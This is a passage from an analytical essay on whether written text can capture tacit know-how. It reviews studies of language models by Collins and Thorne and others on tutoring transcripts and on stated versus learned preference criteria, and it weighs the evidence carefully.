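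She cites experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early openly available language model. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it stopped giving the right answer to a prompt, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then changed the numbers stored there so that the model would associate the Eiffel Tower with Rome. Edits of this kind also changed the model's answers to rewordings of the original prompt and mostly left unrelated facts alone, which should not happen if the network had memorised separate sentences.

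Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to rewordings, and others changed facts that should have stayed the same. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the tracing method may not have found where the model stores the fact. Budding thinks it reasonable to expect the same of newer models, but the experiments she relies on do not test them.

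A further limitation for know-how is that the experiments test how a model stores what it reads, and provide little evidence about whether the text contained anything unstated. GPT-J may have tacit knowledge, in Davies's sense, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but it learned this from text that states it explicitly, as thousands of web pages do. A closer test would look for a mechanism that puts size before colour and then reverse it. If the model began to write "mauve minuscule kettle" as well as "red big ball", but still wrote "lovely little cottage", that would be good evidence that it had learned the norm and not a stock of phrases.

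### Whether such knowledge is tacit because of its structure

People may have left a norm unstated only because stating it would take too long. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, rejects this explanation for tacit knowledge in general. Cheng's main example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he just applied, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist. Cheng argues that no number of if-then rules could capture this skill, because rules are discrete while these quantities vary continuously and depend on one another. If Cheng is right, better recording tools will never overcome this limit.

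But people do write down relations of this kind. Ecologists use two short equations for the numbers of rabbits (R) and foxes (F):

rate of change of R = aR − bRF

rate of change of F = cRF − dF

Here *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are fixed numbers. Each population changes continuously and depends on the other at every moment, yet the equations take only two lines. Equations for Cook Ding's knife would be far longer, and perhaps nobody will ever find them, but mutual dependence does not rule them out. The discreteness of symbols does not rule them out either. A digital recording of a violin is a list of whole numbers, and it can follow the sound as closely as any listener needs. Language models also run on digital computers and learn from discrete tokens, and it is hard to see how they could have acquired any skill from text if discreteness kept skill out of writing altogether.

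Cheng also offers a proof by contradiction. If human-readable rules could describe everything a language model does, those rules would amount to an expert system. Expert systems have turned out weaker than language models, so no such set of rules can exist. But this evidence covers only the expert systems that people managed to build, typically with hundreds or thousands of rules. One with a trillion rules might do much better. Nobody could read it through, but the obstacle would again be the number of rules.

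Cheng's point about mutual dependence still helps explain why the number of rules can grow so large. Cheng lists seven things that affect Ding's cut, among them the thickness of the blade and the direction of the muscle fibres. Suppose each has ten possible settings. If each contributed separately to the right cut, a manual would need 70 entries. If the right cut depends on the whole combination, it could need ten million. An apprentice can instead watch some thousands of cuts and generalise. Similarly, a collection of examples might convey a norm of writing that would be far too long to state as a set of rules. Cheng's comparison of pretraining to an apprentice watching his master works for letters and contracts, which a model can read, but not for Ding's cutting, because no text records what his wrist did.

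### Practices that people carry on in words

The main objection to the whole case is that a model that has mastered the norms of writing has mastered only writing, not other activities such as cooking or governing. It could produce a recipe with the exact tone and layout of an experienced cook's, but for an inedible dish.

About cooking, the objection is right. A cook who seasons soup is responding to how it tastes, and the corpus contains only what people wrote about the taste. But in some practices, writing is most of what people do. A rough test is whether they could carry on the activity by post. Chess players have done so for centuries. The list of moves in a postal game contains everything about the game that passed between the players, and thousands of such lists record a great deal of the judgment that Ryle's maxim-reciting player lacked. What they leave out is the moves that each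 player considered and rejected. Editing, drafting contracts and tutoring by chat also pass the test fairly well. Most occupations are mixed:

| Practice | What people do in words | What text mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a contract | Drafts, objections, revisions | What each side would have settled for |
| Programming | Code, revisions, reviews | Much of the trial and error at the screen |
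| Diagnosing an illness | The patient's account, questions, notes | How the patient looks, and what the doctor feels by touch |
| Governing | Laws, memoranda, speeches, minutes | Who trusts whom, and private bargains |
| Cooking | Recipes, advice, complaints | Taste, smell, movement |

The table is a rough judgment, not a survey result. A transcript would preserve whatever skill a doctor shows in questioning a patient, but only a phrase or two about the lump she found under his jaw.

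The objection also has some force for practices carried out almost entirely in words. In 2023, lawyers in New York filed a federal court brief that cited several cases invented by ChatGPT. The citations had the right form and the cases had plausible names, so the program had learned a good deal about how lawyers write. Competent lawyers also look up every case before citing it, but a finished brief looks the same whether or not they did. Other documents in the lawsuit show that norm. The opposing lawyers wrote that they could not find the cases, and the judge ordered the lawyers who had filed the brief to produce copies.

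## The case that the answer depends on the kind of tacit knowledge

A cyclist has to balance and also ride through traffic. Polanyi made balancing a standard example of knowledge that people cannot put into words. Harry Collins, who studied the laser builders, thinks riding in traffic is harder to put into words. Engineers understand balance well enough to build machines that ride bicycles, but nobody has managed to write down everything a cyclist understands about other people on the road. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether text can hold know-how in general, because people leave things unstated for different reasons and writing can overcome only some of them.

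### Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge

Collins set out three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). He defended this classification in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011) against two reviewers, the physician Stephen Henry and the philosopher Charles Lowney.

People leave relational tacit knowledge unstated for ordinary reasons. They may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". The short wires in the TEA laser are an example. Someone could write down any piece of this knowledge, but text will never hold all of it at once, because people keep inventing things and cannot foresee what a newcomer will fail to ask.

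A good deal of everyday tacit knowledge may be of this kind. Henry and his colleagues filmed visits to the doctor, then interviewed the doctors and patients using the recordings as prompts. When he later sorted their comments by Collins's three kinds, most were about things people had failed to notice during the visit. But the method favours that result, since an interview can collect only what people can put into words.

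Somatic tacit knowledge is unstated because of the limits of the human body. A cyclist who tips to one side stays up by steering into a curve. For a lean of angle θ at speed v, the curve needs a radius of

r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the strength of gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres, and at half that speed it is about 7. Polanyi gave a version of this rule and pointed out that it does not teach anyone to ride. Collins thinks the trouble is only that people cannot do the sum before they fall. On the Moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong, a bicycle would topple about two and a half times more slowly. If it toppled slowly enough, a rider could work from the rule.

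So text can hold somatic knowledge, though in a form that suits a machine with sensors and motors better than a person. Existing text may not hold it, however. A chemist could measure how salty a good cook likes the soup, but hardly anyone has, so a corpus contains many adjectives from cooks and few such measurements.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. In *Bicycling on the Moon* (2007), Collins gave the example of eye contact at a busy junction. A cyclist has to look at a driver in a way that gets him to let her through without provoking him, and a look that works in Amsterdam may not work in Beijing. The community keeps changing such conventions, and people have to judge when each one applies. Collins thinks nobody can turn this into rules "as far as we can foresee". Henry gives the medical example of a flow chart for diagnosing rashes. It presupposes that the patient thought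 the rash worth showing to a doctor, and people in different cultures set that threshold differently.

Collins's account of collective knowledge gives some reason to expect that text can capture it. Lowney quotes him as saying that this knowledge is largely "located in the language of the collectivity rather than in its practices". Collins observed that blind people can talk well about colour. If he is right, a learner might pick up collective knowledge from enough of a community's language even though nobody can state it as rules, much as English speakers pick up the order of adjectives. His doubts about language models therefore have to rest on which language the models get and how they get it.

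### Objections from readers of Polanyi

Lowney thinks Collins draws too sharp a line between bodily skill, which Collins regards as mechanical, and social understanding. A trained fighter may respond to an unfamiliar blow with a suitable move of his own. When a jazz pianist improvises, it is hard to tell whether the next chord comes from bodily skill or from her musical culture. Lowney also defends Polanyi's view that a clue works differently once a person attends to it. On that view, a written list of everything the pianist relies on would still misrepresent how she relies on it.

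Collins replied that Lowney had assigned whole activities to a single kind of tacit knowledge, when all three kinds usually occur together. A fighter could win by hitting his opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but only the community's standards make that a wrong move in a martial art. A machine can do much of what a master baker does, but people still have to judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal.

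This reply saves the classification but makes it harder to apply to text. We can't simply say that text records how to bake but not how to conduct diplomacy. We have to separate the kinds of tacit knowledge within each activity, and Collins admits that the three kinds feel the same to the person who has them. Often the only proof that a piece of knowledge was relational is that somebody eventually wrote it down. "Collective" then partly means "not yet explained", and Collins allows that some future genius may explain collective knowledge.

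Henry's criticism is milder. He says that whether knowledge is tacit ultimately depends on how it functions for the people who rely on it, not on its content. He adds that Polanyi wanted to explain how people come to know things, whereas Collins asks which parts of their tacit knowledge they could make explicit. Collins's question is more useful for a text corpus.

### Passing as a gravitational-wave physicist

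Collins tested what people can pass on through talk by using himself as the subject. In 1972 he first interviewed physicists who look for gravitational waves, which are minute ripples in space from violent events such as the collision of two black holes. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with these physicists than with his fellow sociologists. He could not do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build their apparatus, but he could discuss their physics with them over coffee and dinner.

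He called this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a field's language gained by talking with its practitioners, without practising it. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work. The idea of interactional expertise came out of an argument about artificial intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus had argued that a computer would need a body to become intelligent as people are. Doug Lenat, an AI researcher, answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman severely disabled from birth who had become entirely fluent through conversation.

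*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests of Collins's fluency in the field. In the earlier one, a gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers and tried to tell which was Collins's. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. At the time, *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reported his conclusion that outsiders such as peer reviewers and science journalists can gain the same kind of expertise.

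The first test had only one opponent and seven questions, so it could not show how close he was to the physicists or how far ahead of anyone else. The second test, in 2015, measured both better. B. S. Sathyaprakash, a physicist at Cardiff, wrote eight new questions. One asked how making a laser ten times more powerful would affect a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. Nine people answered, and the markers received all 72 answers in random order. They gave each answer one to four points, so each person could score at most 32.

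| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists (average) | 27 | 19 |
| Harry Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department (average) | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work (average) | 17 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above the astronomers. The social scientists new to the subject could hardly tell anyone apart, so a lay reader's impression that a chatbot sounds like a physicist is very weak evidence of expertise.

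Collins had never done the work, so this fluency does not require hands-on practice, and since both tests were in writing, people can display it in text. The results do not show that he could have acquired it from text. The most successful astronomer said he had relied on seminars, papers he had read for review committees, and semi-popular articles, and his group scored only 19. But he had picked up the subject in passing, while Collins had spent years on it, so the comparison does not show how much talking, reading, or time each contributes to fluency.

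One of Collins's mistakes suggests that he would sometimes have done better to read. When asked why physicists might build a detector underground, he mainly cited wind, which shifts masses of air and so changes the gravitational pull on the mirrors. That was the accepted view when he was close to the field. By 2015 physicists thought the serious problem was seismic ripples in the ground, and a review article had said so in 2011. Collins treats the mistake as a typical result of losing touch with the community, but someone who had only read the review would have answered correctly.

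Fluency also has limits. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) describes how Collins tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself. The attempt was "futile and, perhaps, misguided" and ended in a heated argument with the physicists.

### The paper that physicists declined to study

If talk can teach so much, a learner without access to it may miss a good deal. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in April 2026, Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne argue that language models are in this position.

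Their main example comes from a survey that Collins had carried out some years earlier. He sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor who claimed that the standard interferometers, in which the light travels through a vacuum, could not detect the waves as physicists believed. One respondent called it professionally done and remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." They nevertheless chose not to study it. Collins put together eight reasons for their choice, seven from the physicists' replies and one of his own:

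- Training had taught them to direct their attention elsewhere (Collins's addition).
- The style seemed wrong in ways they could not spell out.
- They had never heard of the journal, of the author, or of any similar article by him (three separate items).
- The author had achieved little in science.
- The journal and the paper mostly cited the same small circle of people.
- It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, long after such attacks had lost their interest.

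Collins and Thorne call these judgments almost entirely tacit and say that physicists learn them mainly in conversation within small groups of experts, which models cannot join. But published records contain evidence for several of the reasons. A program with access to those records could find out how often other physicists cite the author and whether the journal's contributors mostly cite one another. Even "never heard of him" roughly corresponds to an author who is never mentioned in the rest of the literature. The trained sense of style is more likely to be something that only insiders have, though a model might learn some of it from a large collection of mainstream and fringe papers.

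Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria. They object that counting what is common in the literature would rule out every radical idea, whereas physicists consider some wild ideas, especially from people they respect. The objection has some force, but an unknown author with a good radical idea would fare badly with these physicists too, and one of them acknowledged the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". Collins and Thorne also don't report giving the paper to any model, so their example doesn't show what a model would have done.

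A related article, *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of models on insiders' questions. The researchers told a panel of models that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a 1,000-solar-mass black hole and a 10-solar-mass neutron star spiralling together, and asked them to write up the finding for a physics journal. Only one or two models' responses mentioned that a neutron star cannot be that heavy, and none mentioned that LIGO could not have detected the pair. By contrast, two experts gave the standard version of GPT-5.1 between 6 and 10 marks out of 10 for its answers to five questions about the fine structure constant, a much-studied number in atomic physics.

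The LIGO result is a real failure, but the missing knowledge was available in textbooks and public reports, not only in conversation. The top frequency of two objects spiralling together, in hertz, is roughly 4,400 divided by their total mass in Suns. For this pair that gives a little over 4 hertz, and LIGO can detect very little below about 10. The models either did not connect these two facts or followed the prompt, which asked them to write up the finding rather than check it.

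### Knowledge that is still forming

Collins and Thorne give a more general reason to expect models to do poorly at the edge of research. A new idea starts with one person or a few. Experts argue about it in corridors and laboratories, where most such ideas are abandoned, and only the rest reach journals and eventually textbooks. At the start, a model has almost nothing to learn from, and the little that exists may be no more reliable than the output of cranks. Once experts agree, the written record becomes large and consistent, and models do well. When Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, all of them gave the settled answer, which is no.

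The same process explains why the written record of know-how is never complete. By the time physicists have published one trick for making an apparatus work, they are using newer ones that they have only told one another about.

This plausibly explains why public text lags behind what experts know. It is a weaker account of what text can hold, because Collins and Thorne count email and texting as a continuation of conversation once people know one another. In a field whose members work on several continents, much of the discourse that models supposedly cannot reach is already in writing, but it is missing from public corpora because it is private. A research collaboration could train a model on its own email archive and transcripts of its meetings, though these would still leave out what people say over dinner.

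Collins gives a reason to doubt that the emails would be enough. When the first gravitational-wave signal arrived in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from the first two days of discussion, sent by 45 people, of whom he roughly knew only 20. He could follow the technical content but often could not tell how seriously to take a message. A reader would miss most of one physicist's reply, for example, without knowing the person it referred to. Collins had told the physicist that he found an argument very weird, and the physicist agreed but added that perhaps it was less weird considering who had made it.

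But an archive covering ten years of messages, rather than two days, would show which members' alarms turned out to be justified and whose suggestions their colleagues politely ignored. Collins learned people's reputations by meeting them, but a patient reader might learn a fair amount about the same reputations from the replies. The archive would lack the remarks people make only face to face, which may include the frankest judgments.

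Collins and Thorne also consider placing a model that can handle speech among the physicists, to learn as Collins did. They think it would still lack a general training in physics before the specialty, which Collins also lacked. This objection concerns the order and structure of what a model learns, and developers can change both.

### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne altered the famous Monty Hall problem to test models on something new. In the original version, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to B. The contestant should accept, because the chance that the car is behind A was 1/3 at the start and the host's action does not change it, which leaves a 2/3 chance for B.

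In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching, even though the contestant could see the car. About a year later, ChatGPT answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think that either the model had absorbed later online discussion of Fraser's example or developers had put the answer in by hand.

Collins and Thorne therefore wrote a version that nobody had discussed. In it, a few survivors of an apocalypse play the game with a car and two goats. The contestant chooses box A, the host shows a goat in box C, and the contestant may switch to box B. In late April 2025 they gave this version to 20 models, all of which advised switching. Some mentioned the apocalypse only to say that it made no difference. Collins and Thorne also explained the original puzzle to a group of people and asked them the same question. They received 14 replies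 and kept 10, all of which raised the possibility that a survivor would prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with A, where the chance of one is 2/3.

The contrast is striking, but the comparison somewhat favoured the people. Collins and Thorne discarded two replies that gave no reasons and two that got stuck disputing the original solution, but do not report discarding any model's answer. None of the four people whose replies were discarded is known to have considered the goat. Collins and Thorne had also just explained the standard game to the people, who could reasonably guess that the apocalypse had been added for a reason. Some of the people did worse than the models on the arithmetic, and two of the ten put the odds at 50:50.

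Text probably also contained the knowledge the models needed. Novels about the end of civilisation often feature abandoned cars and valuable livestock. A model that was trained on them and still recommended the car failed to apply what they contained.

Collins and Thorne describe such a failure themselves and call it overshadowing. People have written so much about some problems that a model gives the usual answer even when a small change to the problem makes that answer absurd. The writer Nikhil Anand asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for the probability that a dead cat put in a box with a nuclear isotope would be alive a day later. It answered 50 per cent, as if the question were about Schrödinger's cat. He also asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat in a boat that held them both, and it gave a plan with several trips when one was enough.

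Collins and Thorne say that overshadowing, in which a model fails because people have written too much about a similar problem, could equally describe the apocalypse result. That weakens the result as evidence for their main theory, which is that models fail on new problems because people have written too little about them. If either too much or too little writing can cause a failure, almost any mistake can be explained.

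### Whether the models improved or the text did

Collins and Thorne conclude that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing down more solutions. They accept that better designs, larger models and further training also help, but deny that sudden successes on particular puzzles show a new general ability to reason. The rival explanation is that training, especially the trial-and-error training on mathematics and programming that developers now use, has made models better at working through problems that nobody has solved for them.

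Both explanations predict that models will eventually solve the apocalypse puzzle, since Collins and Thorne have published it along with the answer. Repeating their test would therefore not show which explanation is right. A better test would give an unpublished puzzle to two models trained on the same text, only one of which had received the extra training in reasoning.

A similar comparison exists for older models. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, yet several models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o by 32 percentage points and that of o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, by 17.5.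 Both models have the same knowledge cutoff, October 2023, so a growing public record probably doesn't explain the difference. Examples that OpenAI wrote for the later training could still account for part of it.

One of Collins's own trials also favours the rival explanation. He kept the Monty Hall doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way in, and ChatGPT handled this version perfectly, although presumably nobody had discussed it online. Collins and Thorne call the success a puzzle. The model may have learned from discussions of the glass doors that a contestant should use any clue to where the car is, but applying that lesson to goat droppings is much of what people ordinarily mean by reasoning.

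However, the 20 models that chose the car included several trained specifically to reason, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. That training had not led them to account for what the contestant wanted. It had mostly rewarded correct answers to problems with a stated goal, while the apocalypse puzzle leaves the reader to work out the goal. The models were all available in April 2025, so their answers are weak evidence of how later models would do.

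## Whether records of skilled work hold more than experts can say

In the 1970s, knowledge engineers interviewed specialists who could correct a program's answer about a particular patient but could not supply in advance a rule that would have prevented the mistake. If records, like manuals, only summarize know-how, a file of these specialists' work would teach a reader little that an interview would not. But if usage carries unstated norms, a careful reader should find things in the file that the interview missed.

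### Guidance for tutors from interviews and from transcripts

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for maths tutoring. Its material comes from Rose Wang and colleagues, who collected 700 excerpts from tutoring sessions with children in first to fifth grade. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. In one, the tutor asks how many cookies Mike has left if he has four and eats three, and the child answers ten. The tutor calls this a good try and awards a point. Wang and colleagues also asked experienced teachers how they would have replied to each mistake. For this one, a teacher suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

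Wang and colleagues had also interviewed four expert tutors about how they decide what to reply, and condensed the interviews into a three-step framework. The tutor identifies the type of error, such as a guess or a careless slip, then picks a strategy, such as giving a hint, and then identifies the purpose of that strategy, such as motivating the child. Each step has a list of options.

Cho and colleagues compared this interview framework with guides written by GPT-4o. They asked GPT-4o for a general guide to how expert teachers think and gave it no examples, so it could draw only on its training. They also had it write a transcript guide from 320 of the excerpts, each with the novice's reply and the expert's, and a short transcript guide from the same excerpts, limited to three steps to match the framework. GPT-4o's training data ended before Wang and colleagues published their work in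 October 2023, so the general guide should not be a copy of the framework.

The researchers tested the guides in two ways. First, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to 122 mistakes it had not been shown before. Then people with no experience of maths tutoring studied one guide, or none, and replied to five mistakes each. After exclusions, each group had between 85 and 99 people. GPT-4o rated all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and also rated its own replies for sounding human.

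| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: points gained over no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the experts' replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| General guide | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Interview framework | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Short transcript guide | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Transcript guide | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The transcript guide beat the interview framework by about 0.25 points when GPT-4o wrote the replies and by about 0.52 when novices did. The minus sign in the last row means that novices with the transcript guide scored slightly above the experts, although the estimate is too imprecise to show that they matched the experts. The general guide did no better than the framework in either trial. Without examples of experts' replies, GPT-4o could not turn whatever it had learned about teaching in training into better advice than four experts gave in interviews.

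### What the transcripts added

Most of the novices' advantage came from higher scores for caring. Those with the transcript guide scored 0.82 points higher on caring than those with the interview framework, while any difference in usefulness was too small to detect. The reason seems to be simply that the second of the transcript guide's eight steps is to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and the last is to end with encouragement. About 60 per cent of the replies from novices who used it opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40 per cent with the general guide, which leaves tone until its last few steps.

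The experts' framework lists encouragement as one of ten strategies and motivating the child as one of ten purposes, but it omits how often good tutors encourage a child and at what point in the reply. This missing detail looks more like one of Collins's mismatched saliences than like Oakeshott's practical knowledge. The experts could easily have put it into words but left it out, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to mention. Once GPT-4o had written it down, strangers could follow it after a few minutes' study.

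This design could hardly have detected any part of the experts' skill that nobody can put into words. A guide is itself a text about tutoring, so that part would have been lost in going from the transcripts to the guide. The result is good evidence that these experts' account was incomplete and that their replies contained some of what was missing. It leaves open whether the replies also contained something that no guide could state.

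Ordinary teaching advice also did surprisingly well. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write replies using general tips from Georgia Highlands College and the University of Michigan on correcting students. Replies based on either set of tips scored about as well overall as those based on the transcript guide. One set scored higher on caring, but the transcript guide scored higher than either on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points. So public advice already covered the kindness that the interview framework underplayed, and the transcripts added help with the mathematics. When the researchers let the model search all 420 excerpts set aside for training, the resulting guide beat both sets of tips overall. They did not test the tips with novices.

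Format also mattered. Novices who used the short transcript guide did no better than those who used the interview framework, even though the short guide drew on the same excerpts as the full one. A list of ten options is also awkward to read for someone who has never tutored. Some of the gap between the experts' interviews and their transcripts may therefore come from comparing a classification scheme with a set of instructions.

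### Who marked the replies

GPT-4o wrote the transcript guide, wrote the replies in the first trial and did all the marking, so its marks might have been biased towards advice in its own style. Cho and colleagues compared its marks with those of eight students with an average of 35 months' tutoring experience, who rated 40 replies without knowing where they came from. Agreement was 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings. Marks from Grok, a model from another company, gave similar results. These checks make it unlikely that a bias peculiar to GPT-4o explains the results, but its agreement with the tutors was only moderate on usefulness, where a good tutor's skill matters most.

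Nobody measured whether a child learned anything. The novice in the cookie example opened with praise and taught nothing, so an encouraging first sentence does not guarantee good tutoring.

The expert replies were not quite records of practice either. Teachers wrote them afterwards at researchers' request, and the children never read them. Each was paired with a novice's reply to the same mistake, which made it easier to see what experts do differently. An ordinary archive of tutoring chats lacks these pairs and seldom indicates which tutors were skilled.

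The results depended on both the amount of material and the ability of the model reading it. Guides that GPT-4o wrote from one to three excerpts gave unstable results, no better than the experts' own replies. With many more excerpts, the results settled above the experts' level and then stopped improving. Two newer Claude models also did best, or about as well as with any other guide, when they used guides based on transcripts. Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from early 2024, did better with the interview framework than with any guide it wrote for itself. It had received the same kind of excerpts, so they contained the know-how, but the model failed either to extract it or to apply it.

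### Predicting what people will like

Eight steps are not many, and the experts might have matched them in a longer interview. A harder test would be to write down as many criteria as possible and then check whether the records contain anything more. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for judgments of quality. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. People had made these judgments for their own purposes. For example, editors chose stories for a home page, reviewers accepted papers, and Reddit users voted for jokes.

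From these the researchers built 42 prediction tasks, such as whether a paper would win a prize. They compared three kinds of model on them:

- **Programs.** Software checks each text for things it can compute. For code, it can run the tests. For a story, it can estimate the shape of the plot very roughly from the paragraphing and the density of verbs. A trained model learns how much weight to give each check.
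- **Stated criteria.** This model also uses criteria written in words, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles. A language model reads each text and scores it on each criterion.
- **Direct training.** A language model trains on the texts themselves, paired with the human verdicts. Nobody tells it what to look for, though one version also receives the scores on the criteria. The researchers call this the full model.

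The articulability gap is the difference between how well the full model and the stated criteria predict people's judgments. The researchers measured prediction using AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen popular story a higher score than a randomly chosen unpopular one. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

On WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post short stories in response to a prompt, the programs reached 0.609, the stated criteria 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Since guessing already earns 0.5, the researchers subtract it before working out what share of the predictable preference the criteria capture:

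articulated share = (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

The other 43 per cent is what the full model learned from the stories and votes that the criteria did not capture.

### Whether more criteria would have closed the gap

Adding more criteria seems unlikely to close the gap between the criteria and the full model. The researchers drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guides and community rules, and used several automated methods to propose more. On the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and it was levelling off at about 0.668. The researchers extrapolated that a stronger language model for applying the criteria would have added at most 0.031 on any task. Two people also read 50 texts per task that the full model had rated much more highly than the criteria had. They mentioned clear writing, twists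 and novelty, but adding criteria for what they noticed barely narrowed the gap.

So people had words for much of what the criteria missed, such as "novel" and "clear", just as a cook can call a soup "flat". But a reader can't learn from these words alone how to recognise the qualities in a new case.

For a prompt about a necromancer, 22 candidate stories were ranked by the stated criteria and by the full model. The top story under the stated criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with rising tension and a payoff. The full model's top story was a first-person account with no dialogue and a more distinctive voice. Each story came about tenth in the other ranking. Across several thousand machine-written stories, the stated criteria generally favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. This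 resembles Oakeshott's division between the technique a writer can be taught and the style a reader has to learn to notice. The necromancer example cannot show which ranking was better, because no human votes compared all 22 stories.

Where Spangher and colleagues had human choices to compare, the full model matched them more often than the stated criteria did. When the two picked different stories from a group, the readers' actual favourite was the full model's pick 1.5 times as often as the criteria's. For academic papers, judged by the citations they later received, the ratio was 4.4 to 1.

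However, no specialist wrote a rubric for the study. An experienced fiction editor with several months to work on one might have captured things that the automated search missed. "Stated" also means stated in a way that a particular language model could apply. If that model cannot recognise subtext, a criterion about subtext will look useless even though a human reader could use it.

### Spurious cues

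The full model may also have found cues that predict votes without having much to do with quality. A text can contain traces of when someone posted it, for instance, and stories posted at a busy hour may collect more votes. The researchers listed 70 such cues for the story task, including the density of blank lines and the number of punctuation marks in dialogue. They then worked out how much of the full model's score these cues could predict and subtracted that part. The AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, which changes the share:

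0.165 / (0.737 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.237 ≈ 70%

A gap remains, but it is 30 per cent of the predictable preference instead of 43. The stated criteria's share, 70 per cent, may be too high, because this calculation leaves their score uncorrected. The correction can also remove credit for recognising real quality, because it discounts every preference connected with paragraphing or length, not only the model's shortcuts. Short paragraphs may help a horror story along, and a longer story may be better partly because its author had room to develop it.

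The same correction weakened the results more elsewhere. Among 13 tasks, the full model stayed above the stated criteria in only three: story votes, citations of academic papers, and whether a government agency agreed with a public comment. The agency margin was within the noise. Spangher and colleagues regard the other ten results as uninformative because the correction is so severe, yet still conclude that gaps exist in every field. Their point is fair for each of the ten, but the gap clearly survives the toughest check only for stories and citations.

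### How the gap varies

Before that correction, stated criteria captured at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61 to 85 per cent in humour, fiction and academic reviewing. These figures summarise whole fields, and single tasks can fall outside them, as the story votes do. The gap reached 28 per cent in some coding tasks.

Stated criteria captured about 85 per cent of what the full model could predict about votes on Reddit jokes, which is surprising given how hard jokes seem to explain. One of the best criteria was whether a joke misleads the listener before revealing the point. Simple programs captured much less, because misdirection is hard to check for without interpreting the joke, which a language model can do. The result gives some support to Ryle's view that people can usually extract the principles of a skill from those who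 have it, though someone who knows the criteria may still be unable to write a good joke.

Criteria captured most when experts had deliberately selected a few winners, and least when a crowd had voted. Within academia, they captured 64 per cent for prizes, 61 per cent for acceptance and 58 per cent for citations. Across 28 tasks, gaps tended to be larger when the group of judges was larger, with a moderate correlation of 0.46. The researchers connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, but there are other possible explanations. For example, a prize jury may prefer reasons it can state because it usually has to defend its choice, while Reddit users don't have to justify their upvotes.

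Spangher and colleagues tested other explanations of the gap one at a time, including too few criteria, badly worded criteria and weak judges, and none fully accounted for it. What remains may be tacit knowledge or something they did not think to test. They explicitly do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge as a person holds it.

### Texts with verdicts and texts without

The full model had the community's verdict on every story, an advantage that readers of plain text often lack. Without the verdicts, the same stories would show how people on the forum write, but not which stories they admire. GPT-4o had a similar advantage in the tutoring study, because the expert replies were identified as such.

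Some verdicts do get into a text corpus, as when a book reviewer quotes a sentence and calls it clumsy. The choice of what to include can also act as a verdict. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2 in 2019 from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. But a developer who scrapes a forum and strips out the vote counts keeps every word of every story while losing much of what the full model learned from.

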